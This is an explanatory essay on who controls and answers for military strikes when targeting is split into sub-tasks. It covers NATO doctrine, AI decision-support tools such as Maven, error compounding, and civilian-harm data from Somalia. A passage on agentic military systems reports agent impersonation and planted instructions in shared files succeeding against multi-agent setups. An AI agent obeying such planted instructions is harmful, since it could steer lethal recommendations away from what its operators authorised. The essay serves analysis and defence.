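# Accountability and authorisation when military targeting is split into sub-tasks

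## How a strike is divided into tasks

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what or whom to act against, choose a means, and carry out the action. In a modern air or missile strike, most people involved do only one part of this work. Analysts collect and read the data, other staff forecast how many civilians the attack might harm, specialists pick the weapon, a commander approves the strike, and a crew releases the weapon. Software now does a growing share of these tasks. When a strike kills the wrong people, each participant may be able to say that they did their own task properly and that others did the rest. Armed forces generally hold that dividing the work gives them firmer control over violence, while critics hold that it leaves nobody answerable, and both views depend on how the tasks fit together.

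The fullest public description of the process is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), a manual for the alliance's commanders and staffs. "Joint" means that land, sea, air and special forces take part. The manual prescribes how staffs should work, so it is weaker evidence of what they actually do than a record of practice would be. It does not cover close combat or self-defence. Member states also keep their own rules, and the United States alone entered ten reservations to the text.

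### The legal duties

Every attack in war has to satisfy three duties under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the military ones. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose this protection.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive next to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates.
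- **Precaution.** Planners and attackers must take every feasible step to verify the target and keep civilian harm low. They must call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military or the likely harm turns out to be excessive.

Meeting these duties requires knowing what the building is, who is near it and what the weapon will do to both. In a divided process, different people hold this knowledge. Allies disagree about how much knowledge is enough. Under the NATO text, staff who doubt whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. The United States rejects that presumption, arguing that it could demand more certainty than combat allows.

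### The targeting cycle

NATO organises the work as a targeting cycle of six phases. The commander in the table heads the joint task force, the multinational force that the alliance assembles for an operation. The task force's components are the air, land, sea and special operations commands.

| Phase | Who does the work | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | The commander and planning staff, within political limits | Targeting annex to the operation plan |
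| 2. Target development | Intelligence analysts; a validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, normally under the commander | Target folders; joint target list, restricted target list, no-strike list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists and certified collateral damage analysts | Collateral damage estimates; draft prioritised target list |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander, with a coordination board | Approved prioritised target list, and a separate list for each component |
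| 5. Mission planning and execution | Component headquarters, units and crews | Orders to units, such as the daily air tasking order |
| 6. Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Damage assessments; advice to attack again or drop the target |

The North Atlantic Council, made up of representatives of the member states, sets the political limits. It approves "target sets", which are broad categories such as air defences or military supply, and decides how much collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) the operation may cause. A commander who wants to exceed either limit has to ask for permission. The targeting annex passes these limits down, along with the criteria for identifying a target and the names of those who hold target engagement authority, the power to approve a given attack.

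The joint target list holds targets that the board has found valid, but a listing is not an order to attack. The restricted list holds valid targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions, for instance at certain times. The no-strike list holds places and people that law or policy protects.

In phase 3, weapons specialists work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the effect the commander wants. Certified analysts then estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, and can lower the estimate by changing the weapon, the method or the time of the strike. NATO has no estimation method of its own and uses the American one. Detailed data on a weapon's effects typically stay with the states that own it, so a multinational staff may be using figures that some of its members cannot check. Even when the estimate falls within the approved level, the commander must judge whether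 the harm would be excessive.

Approval in phase 4 turns the list into a formal order to the components. A component does not necessarily attack the targets it proposed, so the crew that drops the bomb and the analysts who argued for the strike can belong to different services or, in a coalition, different countries. A national representative can also veto their country's part in an attack.

The receiving unit then plans again in finer detail. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, wrote that this second round may cover the daily movements of local civilians, the time of day, the direction of attack, the spread of fragments and secondary explosions. He also matched the legal duties to the phases. Distinction governs the choice of targets and effects from the start. In phase 2, where several targets offer a similar advantage, staff must choose the one least dangerous to civilians. In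 phase 3, they rule out weapons that would cause excessive harm. The duty of precaution continues into the mission.

The results of assessment feed the next round of guidance. Assessment includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties, but the evidence is often poor. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) points out that harm to civilians may not be visible from the air, and that finding it can require people on the ground. Although the phases are numbered, they overlap and run in both directions.

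### Target development

Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, focused mainly on phase 2, because staff select targets in that phase. She divided it into roughly five functions, which are hard to separate in practice.

Target analysts start with a whole system, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply, and work out which parts matter most to the enemy and where those parts are vulnerable. This can take months. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point may start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant beyond repair. The analysts therefore need expertise in refineries as well as bombs.

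Vetting checks whether the intelligence on a target is correct and whether the target still has the function recorded in its folder. Insurgents using a hospital as a command post, for example, may be gone a week later, and local people may have moved back in. The 2021 NATO edition drops the word "vetting", which it treats as a national responsibility. It uses "quality control" for the alliance's own check, which intelligence staff coordinate at least one level of command above the task force. In the United States, vetting also involves agencies well outside the military command. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* lists the CIA and the National Security Agency among the agencies whose approval a target needs.

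During validation, staff check whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, which are the operation's own orders on when force is allowed. They also weigh political and cultural sensitivity, the likely collateral damage, and the consequences of not attacking the target.

The components then nominate validated targets for attack, and these are ranked by priority. Working groups review the candidates several times before a board presents them to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one. Ekelhof, working from an earlier edition, treated the ranked list as the product of phase 2. In the 2021 edition, the list is drafted in phase 3 and approved in phase 4.

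All of this work happens before anyone fires a weapon, and much of it before anyone has chosen one. An account of a strike that starts with the pilot leaves out most of the people who shaped it. Ekelhof reported an estimate that targeting is 85 to 90 percent intelligence work. The figure is a practitioner's impression, and Ekelhof declined to vouch for its accuracy, but it is consistent with the list of tasks.

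### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much of this work takes place before an attack depends on the time available. In deliberate targeting, staff know of the target early enough to take it through the planned cycle. They either schedule the attack or keep it "on call", fully planned but with no set time. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear unexpectedly, or that staff knew about but did not locate or select in time. It usually takes place within the current 24-hour period. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint targeting doctrine, makes the same distinction between "planned targets" and "targets of opportunity". According to the US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

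A dynamic attack still needs validation and approval. Staff have to fit them into the steps of the single attack, which The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a handbook publisher's page on US doctrine, gives under their colloquial name, the "kill chain":

1. Find: detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: identify it and establish its exact position.
3. Track: keep watching it, and the civilians around it.
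4. Target: settle the legal, collateral damage and safety questions, choose the weapon and obtain final approval.
5. Engage: carry out the attack.
6. Assess: find out what the attack did.

NATO's 2021 edition adds a seventh step, "exploit", before the assessment, for taking advantage of opportunities the attack creates. Deliberate attacks also go through the kill chain, during phase 5 of the targeting cycle, because conditions can change after planning is finished. For these attacks, there may be little work left to do in several of the chain's steps.

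### An F-16 in cloud and rain

Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 fighter pilot with orders to bomb a military compound on an overcast night with heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. The attack is deliberate, and the commander's headquarters approved the target before take-off.

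At the briefing, the pilot receives a target package. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the collateral damage estimate, the recommended type and number of weapons, the exact aim point and the weather forecast. The estimated risk to civilians is low, provided the crew follows the prescribed measures for reducing it.

To "find" the target, the pilot flies towards coordinates already in the aircraft's system to reach the weapon's envelope, the region from which the bomb can reach the compound. To "fix" the target normally means to confirm it with the aircraft's sensors. In this weather, the pilot typically does not confirm the target visually and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the validation done at headquarters. The compound needs little tracking because it does not move.

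The "target" step of the kill chain covers law and collateral damage. In this case, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already dealt with both, and the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the bomb's impact course, angle and velocity. Because the estimated risk to civilians is low, the pilot may be allowed to strike without radioing for approval. Once the aircraft is inside the release envelope, a computer indicates the best moment for release and the pilot presses the switch, which aircrew call "pickling". The bomb then needs no further input from the pilot. Afterwards the pilot can often report little more than a hit, and others have to collect evidence of what the bomb did.

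The pilot thinks the attack is lawful because they trust the chain of command, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. The pilot has never gathered intelligence on the compound or analysed the legality of bombing it.

Ekelhof set out arguments for and against the view that this pilot controls the strike. A pilot who presses a switch on a computer's cue hardly seems to be making an informed decision, but a well-briefed pilot releases a known weapon at a known target and expects a particular effect. She argued that looking for control only in the pilot's actions is too narrow, because people exercise it when they set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and impose restrictions. She called this "distributed control", meaning control spread over many individuals, and sometimes technologies, at different points in the targeting cycle. On this view, there is no single ultimate decision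 comparable to pulling a trigger.

The conclusion rests on fieldwork that few outsiders could have done. Ekelhof held interviews and conversations with over 50 practitioners, including intelligence officers, weapons specialists, commanders, legal advisers and aircraft operators. She also took targeting courses and joined or observed exercises and war games. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research. But the F-16 mission is an illustration based largely on those interviews, with no investigator's record of an actual strike to support it. Its conditions (cloud, satellite-guided bombs, a fixed target, low risk to civilians) also make the pilot's role about as small as it can be. Ekelhof noted that the pilot's role in keeping an attack lawful may be very different in dynamic targeting. The example shows that the person who releases the weapon can be a minor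 decision-maker in a routine strike, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Roorda read the same process differently. In his account, the phases lead to one essential decision, a person's choice to use a particular weapon under particular circumstances, and that choice directly triggers human responsibility. The two accounts can be reconciled. Somebody does give final approval to the strike on the compound, as Roorda's account requires, but that person has not personally established what the compound is, measured its position or modelled the blast. To that extent, Ekelhof is right that the approval draws on decisions others have already made.

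### Why divide the work

A strike is divided into tasks partly because it requires different kinds of expertise. Reading radar images, modelling blast, interpreting the law and flying a fighter are separate professions, and the refinery example also calls for an engineer. No one person has all of this expertise, and neither does NATO as an organisation, which depends on its member states to measure target coordinates precisely.

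Militaries also divide the work because there is so much of it. Ekelhof found in 2018 that a single video feed from one drone took at least three technicians to monitor and report on, and that analysts managed to process only 10 to 15 percent of such footage. NATO members also used up their prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Jack Shanahan, the US general then in charge of bringing artificial intelligence into this work, told Ekelhof that the supply of staff would never meet the demand.

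Armed forces also divide the work so that people will catch one another's mistakes. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted a passage in bold type in the Pentagon's target development manual, in which the Pentagon acknowledged that careless work can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions" for the country and its allies. An analyst who has spent months on a target is badly placed to doubt it, but a second intelligence office, a legal adviser and a board can each look at it afresh and ask a different question. This is the best argument that division secures control, but if the reviewers all read the same folder, they will catch an error in it only when one of them goes back to evidence from somewhere else.

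Armed forces had divided the decision to attack into separate tasks long before they began using artificial intelligence. Ekelhof traced targeting in its modern sense to the arrival of air power in the First World War. The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) ran to 189 pages and replaced manuals from 1989 and 1990. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2008), the edition that Roorda analysed, already had a six-phase cycle. Not every gap in responsibility between the tasks is therefore due to software.

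### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Two kinds of military system dominate the debate, and they are used at different points in the targeting process. A decision-support system analyses data and gives information or recommendations to a person, who makes the formal decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes systems that describe (flagging a vehicle in a video), predict (forecasting troop movements) and prescribe (recommending an action). An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though a person may be able to override it. It does not have to use artificial intelligence, and some classifications include landmines.

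Autonomous weapons operate only in mission execution, whereas decision-support systems can serve several phases of the targeting cycle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can attack it at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a person acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice the error first. Blanchard and Bruun cautioned that the distinction can blur in use, because a person who relies too heavily on the system may passively approve whatever it recommends.

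Ekelhof's F-16 fits neither definition neatly. The computer that cues the release supports a decision, and the bomb guides itself, but people chose the target. Most of the international debate has been about autonomous weapons, and therefore about the final stage of the targeting process. On Ekelhof's account, staff make many of the important choices much earlier.

### Control, authorisation, responsibility, accountability

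Writers on targeting often use "control", "authorisation", "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, though their meanings differ. Control is the power to shape or stop what happens. Authorisation is formal permission from someone entitled to give it. Responsibility is being rightly answerable for an act, and accountability is being made to explain it and face the consequences.

Suppose the compound in the F-16 example had turned out to be full of displaced families. The pilot could have kept the bomb on the aircraft by not pressing the switch, but had almost no control over the choice of target. An analyst who misread the images weeks earlier strongly influenced that choice but had no authority to approve anything. The commander authorised the attack based on a folder that others had compiled. None of these facts alone settles who is responsible, because a person can have control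 without authority, or give permission without knowing enough to make a considered judgement.

NATO places "responsibility and accountability" for obeying the law at all levels, including governments, and treats the two as a single item. It adds that a lower commander who receives a validated and approved target keeps their own legal duties. That rule concerns responsibility, whereas accountability depends on whether anyone can later reconstruct who knew and decided what. NATO staffs must keep formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially in phases 2 and 4. One purpose of collecting information after an operation is to answer allegations of improper conduct. However, target material is routinely classified as secret, so the people with the strongest reason to ask for an explanation will seldom be able to read it.

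## What changes when software does some of the steps

Target files are secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how much of the work on a particular strike was done by software, but it is easier to establish what kinds of task software performs. Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s, and the early ones followed decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Wood, Robbins and colleagues explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from large numbers of examples. They also argue that "AI" covers so many kinds of system that a criticism of one often does not apply to another, so it helps to consider each task separately.

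The first five tasks in the table come from *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, published it in July 2026 with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Wood and colleagues describe software that ranks options. An article carried by Newswav describes weapon matching in software from Palantir, an American data company.

| Task | What the software does | Main weakness |
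|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Flags changes in satellite images or sensor data | Confuses ordinary changes with threats |
| Translation | Renders intercepted messages and online posts in the analyst's language | Loses dialect and context |
| Link analysis | Maps a person's contacts to find members of an armed group | Confuses contact with membership |
| Risk scoring | Combines phone, social media and camera data into one score | Often classes civilians as combatants |
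| Object recognition | Labels vehicles, people and cargo in video | Struggles in unfamiliar settings and light |
| Ranking | Puts targets or courses of action in order | The presentation can sway the person choosing |
| Weapon matching | Proposes a weapon and forecasts damage and civilian casualties | Depends on a correct identification of the target |

Militaries usually combine these tools. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that a military AI system is a series of algorithms "chained together", each feeding the next. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe it, works this way. Image recognition and language software extract signals from satellites, radar and social media posts, and the platform sends an alert when the signals meet a rule set by the user. Staff can then ask the platform questions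 in plain English. Much of that description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without examining it. They are equally cautious about Clearview AI, which claims to hold two billion images from Russian social media and offered Ukraine a face recognition system whose reliability is unclear.

### A fictional strike

Airwars built its explainer around an invented, simplified attack. It says the technology is real and in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but no army has confirmed connecting the tools in exactly this order. The example is useful for showing how one tool's output becomes the next tool's input.

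Two neighbouring countries are at war. Over a month, one side's algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town and flag twelve sites with unusual activity, which the military lists as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks have been coming and going. The military draws a "geofence" around the building, so software logs every phone that enters.

An alert shows that a phone has crossed the line. Soon afterwards the phone sends a text message, which the software intercepts and translates. The words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift can see the original message but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Telecoms records then match the SIM card to a 30-year-old man called Christo.

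The military already scores residents of the town from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. Christo has a seven. The software classes anyone with a seven or more as a member, which turns a probability into a stated fact. If the threshold had been eight, the same evidence would have left him a civilian. Two smaller changes of this kind had already happened. The translation was a best guess, but the analyst received it as an ordinary sentence. The telecoms record showed who had registered the SIM card, and the analyst took it to show who was holding the phone.

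An operator has three minutes to confirm or reject the classification. The file lists two Facebook posts that may endorse the enemy army's actions. About 20 percent of Christo's Instagram followers and 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to that army. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and street cameras have tracked him near one of its main bases three times. The operator skips the remaining evidence and confirms the classification. The software writes an intelligence report for the unit's command, which quickly approves it and sends a surveillance drone.

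The drone's software identifies a truck arriving at the community centre, then two more. It labels the cargo as large boxes or crates and classifies the four people loading it as military-aged males, based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is most likely connected with recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

By this stage the recommendation shows very little of the doubt present in the steps behind it. The interpretation of the cargo depends on the belief that a fighter has just announced a launch, and that belief depends on a translation, a SIM registration and a score. The drone footage adds little new evidence, because trucks at the community centre were the reason for watching it. The footage confirms that the trucks exist, but people moving food or furniture would look much the same.

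### Small errors, large totals

Suppose, for illustration, that a strike depends on six steps, each of which is right 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all six are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, or 73.5 percent.

At least one step is therefore wrong in more than a quarter of cases. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, all six are right in 94 percent of cases. Some errors are trivial, and a later step may expose an earlier mistake, so not every error would put a bomb in the wrong place. Even so, the chain is less accurate than any one of its tools.

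The same arithmetic applies to a chain of people, but software changes the pattern of errors. A tired linguist may misread one message, whereas a translation model that has learned the wrong meaning for a word is likely to repeat the mistake across many messages.

In a second illustrative example, software screens a town where fighters are rare, making up 2,000 of the 100,000 people. It flags 90 percent of the fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 95 percent of the civilians (its specificity).

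- It flags 90 percent of 2,000 fighters, which is 1,800 people.
- It also flags 5 percent of 98,000 civilians, which is 4,900 people.
- Of the 6,700 people flagged, 1,800 are fighters, or 27 percent.

Nearly three in four of the people flagged are civilians, although the software is right about 94,900 of the town's 100,000 residents and its developer could fairly call it 95 percent accurate. Civilians so outnumber fighters that the software flags more of them, even though it flags only a small share of civilians and most of the fighters. If 20,000 of the residents were fighters, the same software would flag 18,000 fighters and 4,000 civilians, so 82 percent of its flags would be correct. Testing a classifier on a population with many fighters can therefore make its flags look much more reliable than they will be in an ordinary town.

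### What a second check adds

The natural remedy is to check the 6,700 names again. How much this helps depends on whether the second check makes mistakes about the same people as the first. The table extends the example by adding a second check with the same sensitivity and specificity, and counts only people whom both checks flag.

| Second check | Fighters still flagged | Civilians still flagged | Share who are fighters |
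|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Independent of the first | 1,620 | 245 | 87% |
| Misled by the same thing in half of the civilian cases | 1,620 | about 2,570 | 39% |
| Same data, same method | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |

An independent check clears 95 percent of the civilians whom the first one wrongly flagged, but it also wrongly clears 180 real fighters. The third row shows the case where half of the 4,900 civilians have some feature that misleads both checks, such as a brother in the enemy army. In the last row, the second check repeats the first one's mistakes exactly, so the additional signature on the file raises confidence without correcting any of them.

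Independent review can improve the six-step chain just as much. If a reviewer at each step catches nine errors in ten and introduces none, the error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and all six steps are right in 97 percent of cases. If the reviewers see only the mistaken translation or outdated map that caused the error, the share of cases with all six steps right may stay at 73.5 percent.

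Two mistakes could undo most of the case against Christo, even though his file appears to hold many separate pieces of evidence. The text message and the Facebook posts all went through machine translation, while the geofence alert and, quite possibly, the six calls depend on him carrying the phone registered to him. The shares of his contacts who belong to the enemy army may also be unreliable. If the military identified those members with the same scoring system, each false label makes that person's friends and relatives look more suspicious too.

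According to Khlaaf's account of an Associated Press investigation, the Israeli military used language models to translate intercepted Arabic and to help decide who belonged on a target list. In one instance the software confused a word for "payment" with "payload", and people went onto a list as a result. An analyst caught the mistake. Rereading the translation alone would probably not have revealed the error, because a message about a payload makes sense. The reader needed the original Arabic or some other knowledge of what the speakers meant. The analyst in Airwars' story had neither. Khlaaf expects that staff under time pressure will often not double-check. The Associated Press case cannot show how often that happens, because mistakes that nobody catches are not reported.

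### Maven and language models in the Iran war

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to speed up targeting by applying algorithms to drone video and other data. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the journalist Namir Shabibi recounts that Google withdrew from the programme in 2018 after protests, and Palantir stepped in. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows the feeds and the algorithms' output on a single display. According to *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, in the magazine Noema, Maven is supposed to combine nine major sensing systems, including video, radar and intercepted signals.

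The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command for the Middle East, has confirmed that his forces use "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports US commanders making the same distinction between supporting an attack and controlling it.

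Accounts of what the tools did are less firm. According to the essay *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, the Wall Street Journal reported, and three other news organisations confirmed, that the US military used Claude during the campaign for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, reached Maven through Palantir's AI platform. CBS News, one of the three, was more guarded. In a passage quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, it reported that its sources considered the use of such programs likely and that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using them. Khlaaf, however, said that the Department of War had confirmed using Claude through Maven for targeting decisions.

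"Target identification" could mean several things. A model might summarise an existing target folder, in which case it can introduce errors into a description that analysts have already checked against other evidence. It might also propose new targets from raw reports, which happens much earlier in the process, so every later step builds on its output. The public accounts do not make clear which of these Claude did, or whether it did both.

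Hudson writes in an opinion article that Maven was used in almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Yet the US military maintains that it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to an article published by Newcastle University (2026). Both statements could be true, because a platform that nearly everyone works in would support nearly every strike, even if staff kept no record of which targets an algorithm had first suggested. The military has been more forthcoming before. Airwars recounts that after strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, the chief technology officer of the same command said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them.

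Running several targeting steps on one platform can make them less independent of each other. The software that Newswav describes identifies a target, matches a weapon to it and forecasts the damage, which together cover much of phases 2 and 3 of NATO's targeting cycle. If a forecast of civilian casualties takes its description of the building from the same database as the target nomination, it cannot expose an error in that description. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that, after the strike on a school in Minab, Palantir upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This addresses part of the problem. Reviewing an old record will help if Maven compares it with newer evidence from other sources.

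An incident at sea during the same war shows how an error can spread through a staff. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a report that circulated across the US military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was entirely false. In Keating's retelling, the military was preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air before anyone discovered the error. How the analyst used AI is not public, so the fault may lie with the software, the analyst's question or a failure to look at the sources. Whatever the cause, other staff received a guess presented as a finished intelligence report and began to act on it.

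### Agents that divide the work themselves

In the systems described so far, people decide which tools to connect and in what order. Newer designs give part of that job to an "agent", a program that can plan a task, query databases, use other software and adjust its plan to the results. Agents are usually built on language models.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents for Brazil's armed forces. An officer sends a request to a coordinating agent, which splits it into sub-tasks and passes these to specialised agents, each with access only to the data and tools its role requires. For example, one agent might combine radar detections with intercepted signals to estimate a threat, while another compares the forces available and a third suggests countermeasures. The officer receives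 a recommendation with the chain of evidence behind it. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons, and the design excludes attacks without human action.

The proposal is a concept without a prototype, and Braga and colleagues acknowledge its risks. Agents built on language models perform markedly worse as tasks get longer, partly because errors accumulate with each action, much as in the six-step illustration. In benchmark tests on civilian systems, attackers who impersonated one agent to another or planted instructions in shared files succeeded in up to 100 percent of attempts where safeguards were inadequate. The design therefore requires authenticated commands, full logs and checks that the agents are still pursuing the authorised objective. Braga and colleagues also want any future prototype tested for how often people override it and how long they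 take to approve its recommendations.

Such a design changes who decides what to ask. NATO's doctrine fixes in advance that somebody must vet the intelligence, estimate collateral damage and consult the no-strike list. If a coordinating agent composes the sub-tasks afresh for each request, it may leave one of these out, and no office will notice the omission unless the designers have made that step compulsory. The specialised agents may also be less independent than they look. Braga and colleagues suggest building the system on openly available language models that Brazil could run on its own computers. If every agent uses the same model, they are likely to miss the same things, and agreement among five of them may be little more reliable than one agent's answer.

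Militaries have begun to use agents for planning. Newswav's article reports that Palantir's technology uses them to stress-test large military plans. An agent's errors are less serious when it tests a plan than when it proposes targets, because a planner can easily reject a bad objection.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Advocates of these systems expect them to make targeting more accurate. Shabibi tested that expectation by comparing Airwars' records of US strikes in Somalia for the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven arrived at Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed US special forces. The Intercept also published the analysis, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, on 18 November 2026. The counts in the table come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold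 Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came with the rise in strikes. If the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike had continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, compared with the 79 recorded. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher death toll per strike. The two increases point to different causes. Maven was supposed to produce more targets, but its supporters had predicted fewer deaths per strike.

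The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either change, as Shabibi acknowledges. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and several other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. A man who had worked on strikes in Afghanistan told The Continent (*A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*) that crews there normally had to satisfy five conditions before an attack and that the requirements in Africa were looser.

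The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under strict rules with strikes under loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would keep the rules roughly constant, but it would leave few strikes to count.

The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* attributes between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007 to declared or likely US actions, counting only incidents with at least fair evidence. US forces have confirmed five. The two periods in Shabibi's analysis total at least 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign, so the two counts probably apply different standards of evidence. Relaxed rules may also have led US forces to count more dead civilians as combatants, according to experts The Intercept cited in 2020.

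Little is known about how well the software worked in Somalia. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. The developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so it was not new terrain in that sense. Failing to detect a vehicle is also a different error from mistaking a civilian's vehicle for a fighter's.

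Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion, but they would look much the same if Maven had made each strike somewhat more accurate and looser rules had outweighed the gain. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept in a reply that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no figures for comparison.

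### The case for greater accuracy

The best evidence on the other side comes from human mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reviewed thousands of incidents, including cases from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, to find out how civilians came to harm. In one, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong place and attacked a location that held civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the aim point with known positions might have stopped the attack. The review identifies such errors as problems for AI to solve. However, it studied how people go wrong and did not measure what happens when software assists them, so it is evidence only of an opportunity.

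Keating cites a broader pattern that automation experts have described for decades: as systems become more automated, total errors fall, while people account for a larger share of those that remain. Targeting could follow that pattern because analysts review only a fraction of drone footage, and software that reviews the rest could find a family that nobody had time to look for.

Palantir has demonstrated a product along these lines at a trade show. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the software, which combines several sources to work out whether civilians are in or next to a building that staff have proposed as a target. The magazine also quotes David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, on the delays that occur without such help. Planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because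 some targets required complete certainty that nobody and nothing else would be harmed. The demonstration proves little about performance in war, but the base-rate example shows an advantage of the design. False alarms put civilians in danger when software nominates people for attack, but they cause a delay or a missed opportunity when it looks for civilians near a target that staff have already proposed. The same error rate does far less harm in the second use, provided that staff do not treat a failure to detect civilians as proof that they are absent.

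According to an article in Lawfare, the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and the fault lies in a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, with or without AI. This explanation fits the Somalia figures at least as well as the view that the software was to blame, because the rules for strikes there also changed.

Critics reply that finding and hitting things precisely has never been the whole problem. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* points out that weapons can now strike within metres of an aim point anywhere on earth, yet attackers still misidentify targets. Just Security describes two strikes on civilian cars, two years and two thousand miles apart, that each came after people were seen loading what turned out to be jugs of water. The second strike, in southern Lebanon in November 2023, killed a grandmother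 and three of her granddaughters. It is not known how the attackers selected either car, so neither case is evidence for or against software. Better object recognition might have correctly labelled the jugs as containers, but determining whether they held water or explosives required other evidence, such as what the family had been doing that morning and why they were on the road.

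## What an approval covers

The person who approves a strike on a car like those two rarely sees what is inside it. They see a file, and their signature gives the crew permission to act on it. An authorisation is permission from someone with target engagement authority for a particular unit to attack a particular target or kind of target, by stated means and under stated conditions. It depends on several findings, each on a narrow question and usually made by other people.

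| Element | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Is the target lawful, current and useful to the commander's objectives? | Whether anything has changed since the check |
| No-strike list | Is this a place or person the force has recorded as protected? | Whether the list is complete |
| Collateral damage estimate | How much harm would this weapon do to civilians nearby? | Whether the target is a civilian |
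| Rules of engagement | Do the operation's orders allow this kind of force against this kind of target? | Whether the target really is of that kind |
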